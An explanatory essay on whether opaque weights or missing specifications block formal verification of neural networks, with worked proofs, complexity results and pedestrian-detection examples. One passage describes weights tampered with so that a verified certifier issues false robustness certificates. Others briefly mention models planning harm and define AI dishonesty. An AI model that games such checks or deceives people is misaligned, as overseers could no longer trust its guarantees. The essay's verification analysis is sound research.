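# Opaque weights or missing specifications: what stands in the way of verified AI

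## What a proof about an AI component requires

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property. Chip designers use it routinely, and Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that apply it to hardware or software. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input the system could receive, even when there are infinitely many.

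For roughly a decade, researchers have been trying to extend the method to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and language models. They have had partial success, and they disagree about what holds them back. Some say the obstacle is the networks themselves, which are huge arrays of numbers that are hard to prove things about, while others say it is the lack of any exact statement of what the networks should do.

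### The three inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. A program called a verifier tries either to prove that S satisfies Φ when operating in E or to find a counterexample, a case where Φ fails. Some verifiers return "unknown" if they can do neither. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the system.

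Φ has to be a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough to prove or refute. For a self-driving car, S might be the whole vehicle, E the traffic and roads around it, and Φ the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from other objects. A requirement on the whole system like this one is a system-level specification, and it does not refer to the neural network that processes the camera images.

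S can also be the network alone. The environment then shrinks to a condition P on the network's inputs, and the property becomes a condition Q on its outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the resulting standard form, where f is the network:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

A "yes" from a sound verifier establishes that S meets Φ, but not that Φ is what anybody wanted. Engineers call the proof "verification" and the judgement about Φ "validation". In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) repeats: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product?

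Validation sometimes takes almost no work. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts. The factorial already had a mathematical definition, so there was little to get wrong in specifying what the routine should return.

Most requirements start out in ordinary language, and the gap between them and the formal specification can be wide. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's test set includes 182 pairs in which the specification deliberately doesn't match the requirement. These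 pairs are based on textbook programs in the verification language Dafny, and all of them pass verification.

The environment assumption P needs the same scrutiny. If P admits only easy inputs, the proof is valid but nearly worthless. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) raises this risk about AI agents that write their own specifications.

### A small proof, and one that cannot start

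A neural network is a stack of layers, in which the output of each layer is the input of the next. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in A and b.

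A very small example is the network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), which has one weight, one constant and one ReLU. The claim to prove is that f(x) is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Here S is f, E is the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and Φ is f(x) ≤ 1.

1. Since x lies between 0 and 1, 2x lies between 0 and 2.
2. So 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1.
3. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so f(x) lies between ReLU(−1) = 0 and ReLU(1) = 1.

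Three lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs through bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can give for a set of inputs. If Φ had been f(x) ≤ 0.5, the attempt would have failed, and x = 1 would be a counterexample.

The same form can hold a more useful requirement, that the output is "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian:

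for every camera image x, f(x) = "pedestrian" if and only if Pedestrian(x).

Most of this is well defined. An image x is a list of pixel values. The network f may have millions of weights, but all of them can be written down. "If and only if" is ordinary logic. The phrase "every camera image" is harder to define. It is exact if it means every possible array of pixels, but then it covers mostly noise. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use.

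The proof cannot be completed because Pedestrian(x) has no definition. The symbol should be true of exactly those pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries a partial definition in formal logic, an object with connected legs, arms, torso and head, and concludes that this only replaces one undefined symbol with several. Replacing f with a page of readable code would still leave Pedestrian(x) undefined.

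### The claim about opacity

In both explanations, a component's representation is the form in which it encodes its behaviour, such as weight matrices, a decision tree or program code. A representation is opaque if it is hard for people to read or for provers to reason about.

The opacity claim is that even with E and Φ fully defined, weight matrices prevent people and verifiers from establishing Φ, and that a better representation of the same behaviour would make the proof possible. Open-world tasks are those whose possible inputs and situations nobody can list or define in advance. The missing-specification claim is that no Φ expresses what people want for such tasks, so no change of representation can yield the proof. Both claims could be true of the same component, but they differ on which repair would help.

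Opacity itself bundles together three difficulties that behave quite differently: size and branching, rounding, and unreadability to people.

Proofs take more computation as networks grow and branch. Take g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), again for x from 0 to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives a range from 0 to 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together, but bound propagation treats them separately. Splitting the problem at x = 1/2 proves the tighter bound, since in each half one term is 0 and the other is at most 1. Every ReLU can be split this way, into a case where it outputs 0 and a case where it passes its input on. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which for n = 300 is a 91-digit number.

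This barrier is computation time. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, an algorithm can decide any property built from linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers. But even for the narrower standard form given earlier, with P and Q built from linear inequalities, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete (Cordeiro et al.), so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

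Because of rounding, a proof may also be about the wrong S. The proofs above treat numbers as exact, but many networks run in float32, a 32-bit format that rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in this format and to 1 in the 64-bit format. The order of additions also affects the result, and parallel hardware can change that order from run to run. The paper therefore distinguishes the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed one, and shows that a verifier can be sound for the theoretical network but wrong about the deployed one. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, leaves out implementation details that a proof about the deployed network would need, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

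How much this matters in practice depends on who made the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that certifies local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. The program uses exact arithmetic and has itself been formally verified. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, whereas users of these models care about distances of 0.141 to 0.3. At those larger distances, a search around real test images found none.

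Murray then tampered with the classifier for handwritten digits, adding a huge constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Rounding therefore seems to be a serious problem mainly when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

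Unreadable weights are a problem for people. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first network's weights are all 0, 1 or −1, and a reader can work out in a minute that it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute something close to the maximum, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the matrices.

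A proof is no harder for the second network than for the first. Going through the cases for each ReLU shows that, for all inputs between 0 and 1, its output exceeds the larger input by more than 0.06 and less than 0.15. People can check this without understanding the weights, though they need some understanding of a component to inspect it by eye or make sense of a counterexample.

### The claim about missing specifications

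Some specifications are missing because nobody has written them yet, though people who know the task could. This is normal for ordinary software, where, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes, verification tools go unused because there is no specification to verify against. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* puts the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" in this class. By the same analysis, the requirement cannot be completely specified if "obstacles" is replaced with "pedestrians".

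A specification is missing in the stronger sense when it cannot be written at all. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that functions requiring perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", and Wing has a similar doubt about transparency and ethics. These claims rest on the failure of attempts so far and on arguments about the nature of human categories, and nobody has proved them. Still, developers tend to use a neural network precisely when they have no definition to program from, so the tasks that are hard to specify are bound to end up with neural networks.

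A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification covers only some of the required behaviour. The property f(x) ≤ 1 is partial, since a function that always returns 0 also satisfies it. The complete specification would be that f(x) is 0 up to x = 1/2 and 2x − 1 from there on. The sorting example went wrong because somebody mistook a partial specification for a complete one.

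Partial specifications exist for pedestrian detection. For example, one can require that the output stay the same when the contents of the image move one pixel to the right. This requirement is exact, and a verifier can work on it. But a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies it, and is also perfectly robust, since its output never changes. The missing-specification claim is therefore that the provable statements about perception are too weak to exclude the errors people fear, and its force depends on how weak those statements turn out to be.

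*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* is an early attempt to compare the two obstacles. It scores how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, remain usable when only one obstacle is present. Strongly recommended methods count double.

| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
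|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable component | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable component | 26% | 97% |

By these figures, unreadability hinders verification more than a missing specification does, and the reverse is true for testing. But the scores are weak evidence about proofs, because the standard's verification methods include inspections and walkthroughs, in which a person reads the design. Bollig's second network shows that a proof can succeed on a component that a person can't read. Comparing the two obstacles for proofs therefore requires asking what would become provable about an AI component if it gained an exact specification but its weights stayed opaque, and what would become provable if it became readable but still had no specification.

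## The case that the weights are the obstacle

The opacity claim has a popular version, about what people can understand, and a technical version, about how much computation a proof takes.

### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

The slogan of the popular version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It goes back at least to *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that lists 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. One is that nobody knows what happens inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". *AGI Ruin* argues that graphs of where a language model focuses its attention don't help show whether the model is planning to kill people.

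Yudkowsky doesn't think readable weights would solve the problem. Someone who found a harmful plan in the matrices would still not know how to build a powerful system without one. The concepts behind the numbers are also likely to be alien to people, and so hard to follow even after decoding. His essay even includes a form of the missing-specification claim, that nobody knows of a test on a webcam's images that only a safe world could pass.

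Others drew a simpler lesson from the slogan, that developers should build AI out of something more legible than matrices. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that no such alternative is likely to exist. Every generally intelligent system so far, animal or artificial, consists of huge numbers of simple connected units, and neural networks overtook decades of hand-built programs for vision, speech and translation within a few years. If intelligence needs such units, matrices are a fairly legible way to arrange them. The units compute in step, unlike biological neurons, which fire at irregular times. Anyone with the file can also read every weight, while measuring the strength of even one connection on an analog device could be a major undertaking.

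1a3orn also attributes the difficulty to the subject matter. A system that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to encode much of what people write about, and any representation of that much knowledge would be hard to read. This point weakens the opacity claim more, because it implies that a translation into code would be unreadable too. But it is a prediction, and it is much less persuasive for a network with a narrow task, such as steering.

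One commenter on the essay objected that its argument undermines itself. If interpretability research can work out what computations a network performs, the commenter argued, then a higher-level program with the same content exists, and people can reasonably wish that developers had written it directly. 1a3orn replied that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Any ReLU network seems to have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but the tree may be extremely large, and a method that searches for trees directly might never find it.

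Another commenter offered chess as a counterexample. Programmers used to write rules for evaluating chess positions by hand, and those rules worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. The example shows that a demanding task can have a readable representation, but that an unreadable one can perform better. A third reader thought the essay made networks sound too easy to read, since networks tend to pack several concepts into the same units, and 1a3orn agreed.

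There was more agreement about modularity. A commenter who had studied the brain proposed keeping the matrices but connecting them in fixed ways through deliberately narrow channels. 1a3orn supported the idea but expected limits on how modular an intelligent system can be.

### Guarantees for separate components

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) suggested that AI systems would be easier to verify with a "componentized architecture", with distinct modules for tasks such as predicting what will happen, estimating the current state of the world and choosing actions. Engineers would prove a guarantee about each module, then combine the guarantees based on how the modules connect.

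If one module turns every input that satisfies P into an output that satisfies Q, and the next turns every input that satisfies Q into an output that satisfies R, then together they turn every input that satisfies P into an output that satisfies R. This can be proved without analysing both modules at once. Russell and his co-authors could point to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof against a formal specification, as evidence that complete pieces of software can be verified. They also conceded that the field lacked a formal theory for describing and comparing designs for AI systems.

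A network trained in one piece has no modules of this kind, but a verifier can treat each of its layers as a component. Bound propagation does this, and the guarantee it carries from one layer to the next is a range for each number. Engineers can design the connection between two modules so that a short guarantee is enough. Nobody designs the layers of a trained network that way, and a range often leaves out something the next step of the proof needs.

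### How the cases multiply

The absolute value of x, written with two ReLUs, shows the same loss as the earlier example g:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x from −1 to 1.

As with g, bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 2, but splitting (here at x = 0) recovers the true range of 0 to 1.

An overestimate by a factor of 2 can grow with depth. Suppose we feed 2y − 1 into another copy of the same two ReLUs, and continue in this way. Since 2y − 1 runs from −1 to 1, just as x did, the output of every copy lies between 0 and 1. But the factor by which bound propagation overestimates the output doubles with each copy.

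| Copies in the stack | ReLUs | True maximum | Maximum by bound propagation | Straight pieces in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Splitting still gives the right answer, but a verifier that follows every case to the end has to handle 1,024 of them for a network with only 20 ReLUs.

A person who notices that each copy computes an absolute value can prove the bound for any depth in a sentence. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its absolute value lies between 0 and 1, and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives a number between −1 and 1 again. A verifier gets the same advantage if the program has an "absolute value" instruction in place of the two ReLUs. With a rule for that instruction, bound propagation is exact at every depth and needs no splitting.

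This example is about as strong as the case for opacity gets. The two versions have the same behaviour and specification and differ only in representation, yet the proof is trivial for one and either useless or slow for the other. The usual training process adjusts weights for accuracy, and nothing in it favours structure that a proof could exploit. However, the stack is tidy because it was made by hand. A trained network might only approximate an absolute value, as one of Bollig's two small networks approximates a maximum, and there may be no short program that matches the network exactly.

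A ReLU is "on" when it passes its input along and "off" when it returns 0. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and many of them may never occur. In the two-ReLU example, no input turns both ReLUs on, so at most three of the four combinations occur.

The number of on/off combinations that can occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. In a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Three hundred lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with one combination, and a computer can check that many quickly. With 300 or more inputs, all 2³⁰⁰ combinations become possible. Even an image of 18 by 18 pixels has 324 inputs. Depth also matters. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025),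 the number of regions in a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each grows no faster than n to the power h × d.

### What the NP-completeness result covers

Complexity theory gives a better reason for pessimism than the huge number of cases, since a clever algorithm might skip nearly all of them. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) examines the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier, which concerns searching for a counterexample when the input and output conditions are lists of linear inequalities.

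A problem is "NP-complete" if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a fast method for finding solutions would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues had already announced the result, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

The checking half of the proof needs evidence short enough to verify quickly. Katz and colleagues used the offending input, but did not show that its numbers can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off setting of every ReLU. Given those settings, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

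The hardness half of the proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The translation uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and works roughly as follows.

1. "Not A" becomes 1 − A.
2. "A or B or C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise.
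3. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. The formula has a solution exactly when this sum can equal the number of clauses.
4. The network would also accept an input such as 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To exclude it, the network computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 for each input x, and the output conditions require the result to be 0. That happens only if x is 0 or 1.

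The last step reuses the absolute-value network, shifted by a half. So a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

The problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. "Simplest" in the paper's title refers to restrictions like these, but the networks can still have many units, because longer formulas need larger networks. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues add that deciding whether a network can ever produce a positive output is NP-hard even with one input, provided that the network can be arbitrarily deep.

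Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a limit on overestimates like the ones in the table.

These are worst-case results, so a verifier could still work quickly on most of the networks that people train. Ordinary code also presents the same difficulty. A programmer can write a 3-SAT formula as a few lines of code without loops, and deciding whether that code ever returns "true" is the same NP-complete problem. Programs with loops are harder still, since Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

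Decision trees show the same thing even more clearly. A single tree is easy to verify because a verifier can check each of its leaves in turn, but many practical systems add up the outputs of a large number of trees. Suppose each clause of a 3-SAT formula gets its own tree, which tests the clause's three variables and returns 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The total can reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution, so verifying the sum is NP-complete even though each tree is easy to read.

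So the worst case gives little reason to prefer code or trees to matrices. The opacity claim has to rest on practical cases, where programmers can choose a structure to suit the proof. Network designers can also do this to some extent. Froese and colleagues consider networks built so that the output is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the input. For these networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute one standard measure of how sharply the output responds to changes in the input. Computing the same measure for ReLU networks in general is NP-hard.

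### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Knowing that a problem is NP-complete does not settle how slow its best algorithm must be. To estimate that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*.

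The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which is only slightly less than exponential. For a million variables, √log n is about 4, so the exponent is about a quarter of n, ignoring constants. The algorithm is far from polynomial, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that it therefore doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Network verification is still NP-complete.

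Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including at least one on network verification, have lost their support. In a September 2026 version of their paper, weeks before the refutation, Froese and colleagues relied on the hypothesis to conclude that going through a network's linear regions one by one is essentially the fastest possible exact method. A much faster exact method may exist, but the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't automatically provide one, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can enlarge the problem by more than the algorithm saves.

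Other results in the paper don't depend on the hypothesis. One concerns networks with few inputs and many units. For these, a running time such as 2ᵈ × n² would be useful, because the number of inputs d doesn't appear in the exponent of n. Froese and colleagues show that an algorithm of this type for network verification would yield one for the problem of finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Most researchers believe that the graph problem has no such algorithm. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this, so its refutation removes one reason for this belief but doesn't show that it is false.

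The refutation changes little in the dispute about opacity, because the hypothesis implied that hard formulas would take a long time in any representation, including readable programs and sums of small trees. Ramamohan Paturi, one of the researchers behind the hypothesis, expects that the research built around it will not disappear, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

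### Extracting code from networks

If weights are the obstacle, one remedy is to keep what a network has learned and discard the weights. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of *Research Priorities*, proposes this for the most powerful future systems. Developers would use neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, but would not deploy the networks. A person would write a formal specification, an AI system would write a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small proof checker would check the proof. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people ask for programs in plain English and may get bugs.

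Users would have to trust the checker, but not the AI system that wrote the program. Finding a program and a proof can be very hard, but checking a finished proof is mechanical, and Tegmark says 300 lines of Python would be enough for the checker. Similarly, if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the code and verify it rather than ask him to steer the rocket.

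Tegmark's plan is less demanding than translating a network faithfully. A decision tree that reproduced the ten-copy stack exactly would need at least 1,024 endpoints, but a vericoded program can disagree with the network that inspired it, as long as it meets the specification. Nobody has to prove a theorem about the weights or find out how they work.

It is uncertain how much of a system's knowledge can be turned into programs. Tegmark observes that cats can't code at all, while people can express a modest fraction of what they know as programs. Tegmark conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting what they know. Human experience supports this only partly, since people recognise faces easily but are very bad at writing down rules for doing it. If 1a3orn is right about subject matter, a program that captured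 everything a language model has learned would also be enormous.

The clearest successes involve tasks with exact definitions. 1a3orn mentions small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered after "grokking", an abrupt change from memorising examples to following a general rule. These networks typically learn small arithmetic problems, such as adding hours on a clock face, for which anybody can state the correct answer in a line. Tegmark's own evidence comes from AI systems that wrote verified programs in Dafny, Rust and Lean. A person supplied the specification for each task, so these results test whether AI can turn a specification into code, not whether a skill that exists only in a network's weights can become a program.

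The 3-SAT result of October 2026 is a more impressive case. According to Enter.co, an internal OpenAI model found an algorithm that counts the solutions of certain logical formulas, and a day later the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The network is opaque, but people can study the algorithm and check its proof without looking at the network's weights. This is very close to what Tegmark has in mind. The result was possible because "count the solutions of this formula" already had an exact meaning.

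Progress in interpreting how networks handle open-world subjects has produced nothing comparable. 1a3orn's examples include a unit that responds to Pokémon and an edit that makes a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These findings give people some insight into a network and some control over it, but they don't yield a program to verify, and it is unclear what specification such a program would have to meet. Tegmark's plan leaves the writing of specifications to people. In 2016 Russell and colleagues, Tegmark among them, noted that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, a common observation in software verification.

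## The case that the missing specification is the obstacle

For some tasks, a correct specification may not exist at all. The usual argument for this starts from the reason developers train networks.

1. Developers train a network when they can't write down a rule for the task.
2. A complete specification fixes the right output for every input, so it would itself be a rule for the task.
3. A component that developers had to train therefore has no complete specification.
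4. Recognising people in traffic and holding a conversation are tasks of this kind, so the components that people most want to verify are the ones with nothing to verify them against.

Bollig argues that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a network to classify pictures of animals. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) make the same point about self-driving cars in *CAMUS*. Checking that a network has found every pedestrian in an image requires knowing where the pedestrians are, and a method that could locate them faultlessly from the image would already do the network's job.

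*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes a rule for car makers based on this reasoning. Before using machine learning to meet a safety requirement, a company would have to assess whether ordinary programming could meet it acceptably, and use ordinary programming if so. A company that followed the rule would use trained components only where it had no complete specification.

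Others doubt that every task can be specified. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues asked what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. They thought a specification might be impossible to write for tasks that involve some version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, extends the doubt to any task that imitates human perception.

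Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, calls a system "technical" if a mathematical predicate determines whether its output is correct for a given input (*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Nearly all traditional hardware and software is technical, as are a minority of AI systems, such as chess programs. He calls systems that take in or produce language or sensory data "non-technical", because somebody has to interpret the data before judging the output. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Autonomics* (2019), says that it is hard to formalise every aspect of an autonomous system, and even harder to state the desired behaviour in terms that match what users and engineers expect.

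Sifakis also blames opacity, and maintains that people can test neural networks but never prove anything about them. That goes too far, since a verifier can prove bounds on a small network that nobody can read.

### Difficult or merely expensive

In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of GCC within a year. GCC is a widely used compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Dodds expects humanity to survive, because researchers have already built one verified compiler and governments could hire huge numbers of mathematicians to repeat the work on a larger scale, perhaps for less than two billion dollars.

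If the aliens ask for a verified web browser instead, humanity is lost, because nobody can formally state what a web browser is, and more money would not obviously help. Dodds thinks most software is like this, and that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are a small and unrepresentative group. Their specifications are mathematically clean and stable, and designers and users agree on them. For a compiler, the core requirement is that the translated program behave as the original does, and the programming language's definition specifies that behavior.

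Most other systems have too many partial descriptions, which contradict each other. When asked for a specification, a client may give Dodds a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose. If the system violates that document, the client may say that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that behaviour six months ago. Writing a formal specification together is not much easier, because it raises questions about situations the client has never considered. Even PDF, which has a published standard, has no specification that matches how PDF-reading software behaves.

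Programmers wrote these systems in ordinary code, so opaque weights can't be the reason they lack specifications. But Dodds's evidence is a consultant's experience, and it tells us more about which specifications exist than about which could be written. A client who has never thought about a situation could still decide how the system should handle it. Dodds also only hypothesizes that, once a good specification exists, verification is feasible but takes a lot of resources. That hypothesis is based on programs that people designed, and it may not hold for trained networks.

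### Pedestrians as patterns of pixels

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, each from 0 to 255. The number of possible images has more than four million digits. A definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels has to sort every possible image into those that show a pedestrian and those that don't.

Labelled photographs are one kind of definition, and in machine learning they are often the only one. A million correctly labelled photographs specify the output exactly for those million inputs, but not for any other input.

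A general definition of a pedestrian needs conditions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* treats its list of connected body parts as enough to establish that a standing figure is a pedestrian. It adds the condition that every pedestrian should be less than eight feet tall. Neither condition decides some cases, such as a person in a wheelchair who has one arm missing and whose head is hidden behind something.

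Both conditions also have exceptions. A mannequin has all the right parts, and a person on stilts can be over eight feet tall. Excluding everything in a shop window would add another term, "shop window", that is as undefined over pixels as "leg". Height isn't a property of an image either, because a nearby child can take up as many pixels as a distant adult.

Engineers can avoid some of the undefined words with a description closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that a program fits to the pixels. Deformable Part Models work roughly like this, and researchers have used them successfully to detect pedestrians. However, such a model is partly learned from examples, so anyone who used it as the specification would need another way to decide whether the model was right.

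A better vocabulary can't remove every difficulty, because different scenes can produce the same image. Suppose a camera faces a life-size poster of a woman at the kerb. If the print is good enough, the camera records the same array x that a real woman would have produced. Pedestrian(x) has to be either true or false, and either answer is wrong for one of the two scenes. A person's reflection in clean glass raises the same problem, as does a person in a convincing litter bin costume.

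Several images in a row would be enough to distinguish most posters from real people, since a flat picture changes differently from a body as the car approaches, but they would help less with the costume.

### Pedestrians as part of a scene

A definition over physical scenes works much better. Let a scene s be a list of the objects around the car, with their positions, materials and movements. Let Pedestrian(s) be true if a living human is within 30 metres of the car and not inside a vehicle. The poster, the mannequin and the reflection no longer count as pedestrians, but the person in the costume does.

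Some cases remain open, such as a man with one leg out of a taxi or a girl on a scooter. A committee could rule on them one by one, much as in traffic law. Its rulings would be exact, though a little arbitrary. So the concept of a pedestrian is less mysterious than attempts to define it in pixels suggest.

The trouble comes when the requirement has to mention the network, which receives images and not scenes. If g is the process that turns a scene into an image, the requirement becomes:

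for every scene s, f(g(s)) = "pedestrian" if and only if Pedestrian(s).

Nobody has an exact description of g for the real world, which would have to include the camera, the weather, the light and the surface of everything in view. Even with an exact g, no network could meet the requirement, because the person dressed as a litter bin and the real litter bin give the same image but call for different answers.

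A fair requirement would not count a miss as a failure when too little of the person is visible to recognise. Deciding what is too little brings back human judgement, because the standard is what a competent driver could recognise. An exact numerical threshold would be wrong. For example, a rule that applied only when at least a fifth of the body was in view would allow a network to miss a head above the roof of a parked car, which any driver should notice.

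Girard-Satabin and colleagues replace the real g with a simulator, a program that draws an image from a list of settings. The settings include how many pedestrians there are and where they stand, so the property can refer to them directly:

for every s the simulator accepts, Φ(s, f(g(s))).

Since f and g are both programs, this statement is completely formal. As a proof of concept, the team trained a toy version of a car's perception unit and proved that it never misses the relevant information in the simulated images. The proof also covers images that nobody ever generated. But "pedestrian" here means whatever pattern the simulator draws for one, a characterisation the paper describes as simplistic, so the proof doesn't cover costumes unless the simulator includes them.

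A car maker can sometimes avoid specifying what a pedestrian is by requiring the car to detect every obstacle, which is a stricter requirement but one that can be specified. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* recommends this kind of substitution where the stricter requirement still leaves a usable product. Detecting every obstacle is enough for avoiding people, but not if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

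### Misinformation and honesty

For language, Sifakis gives the example "What is the capital of France?" No formal rule connects those words to "Paris", only a statistical association and human judgement. The example is weaker than it looks because, as Sifakis concedes, people can check factual answers unambiguously. For one fixed form of question, a table of countries and capitals would be a complete specification. The table is no longer enough when users can phrase the question however they like, or ask it inside a story where a character gets the answer wrong.

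Many people would like to prove that a model does not produce misinformation. Defining misinformation as any false statement would require a formal account of which statements are true, on every subject. That definition would also ban fiction, while allowing somebody to post a genuine photograph of an old flood during a new one. Even if the caption names the town accurately, people who see the photograph will believe something false.

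The second definition of misinformation is anything likely to leave people with false beliefs. This is closer to what the word means, but whether a text qualifies depends on who reads it and where. An invented news report about a burst dam is harmless in a novel but dangerous on a town's social media page. The words are identical, so no predicate over the words alone can separate the two cases, just as no predicate over pixels can separate the woman from her poster. A better camera might help with the poster, but no comparable improvement would help here, because the model writes the text before anyone uses it.

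A developer could ban a list of known falsehoods word for word. A verifier could check a model against that ban, but a user could get around it with a paraphrase.

Honesty is a slightly different case, because a formula for it exists. In logics about what agents know, Sifakis notes, an agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) and knows(x, not p).

The formula is precise, but evaluating "knows" requires access to what the agent knows. This is possible if the agent keeps its knowledge in an explicit database, as in the architecture Sifakis proposes. A language model's weights contain no such list of entries. Opacity is therefore part of the reason the specification is missing in this case, because a more readable representation might make it possible to define "knows".

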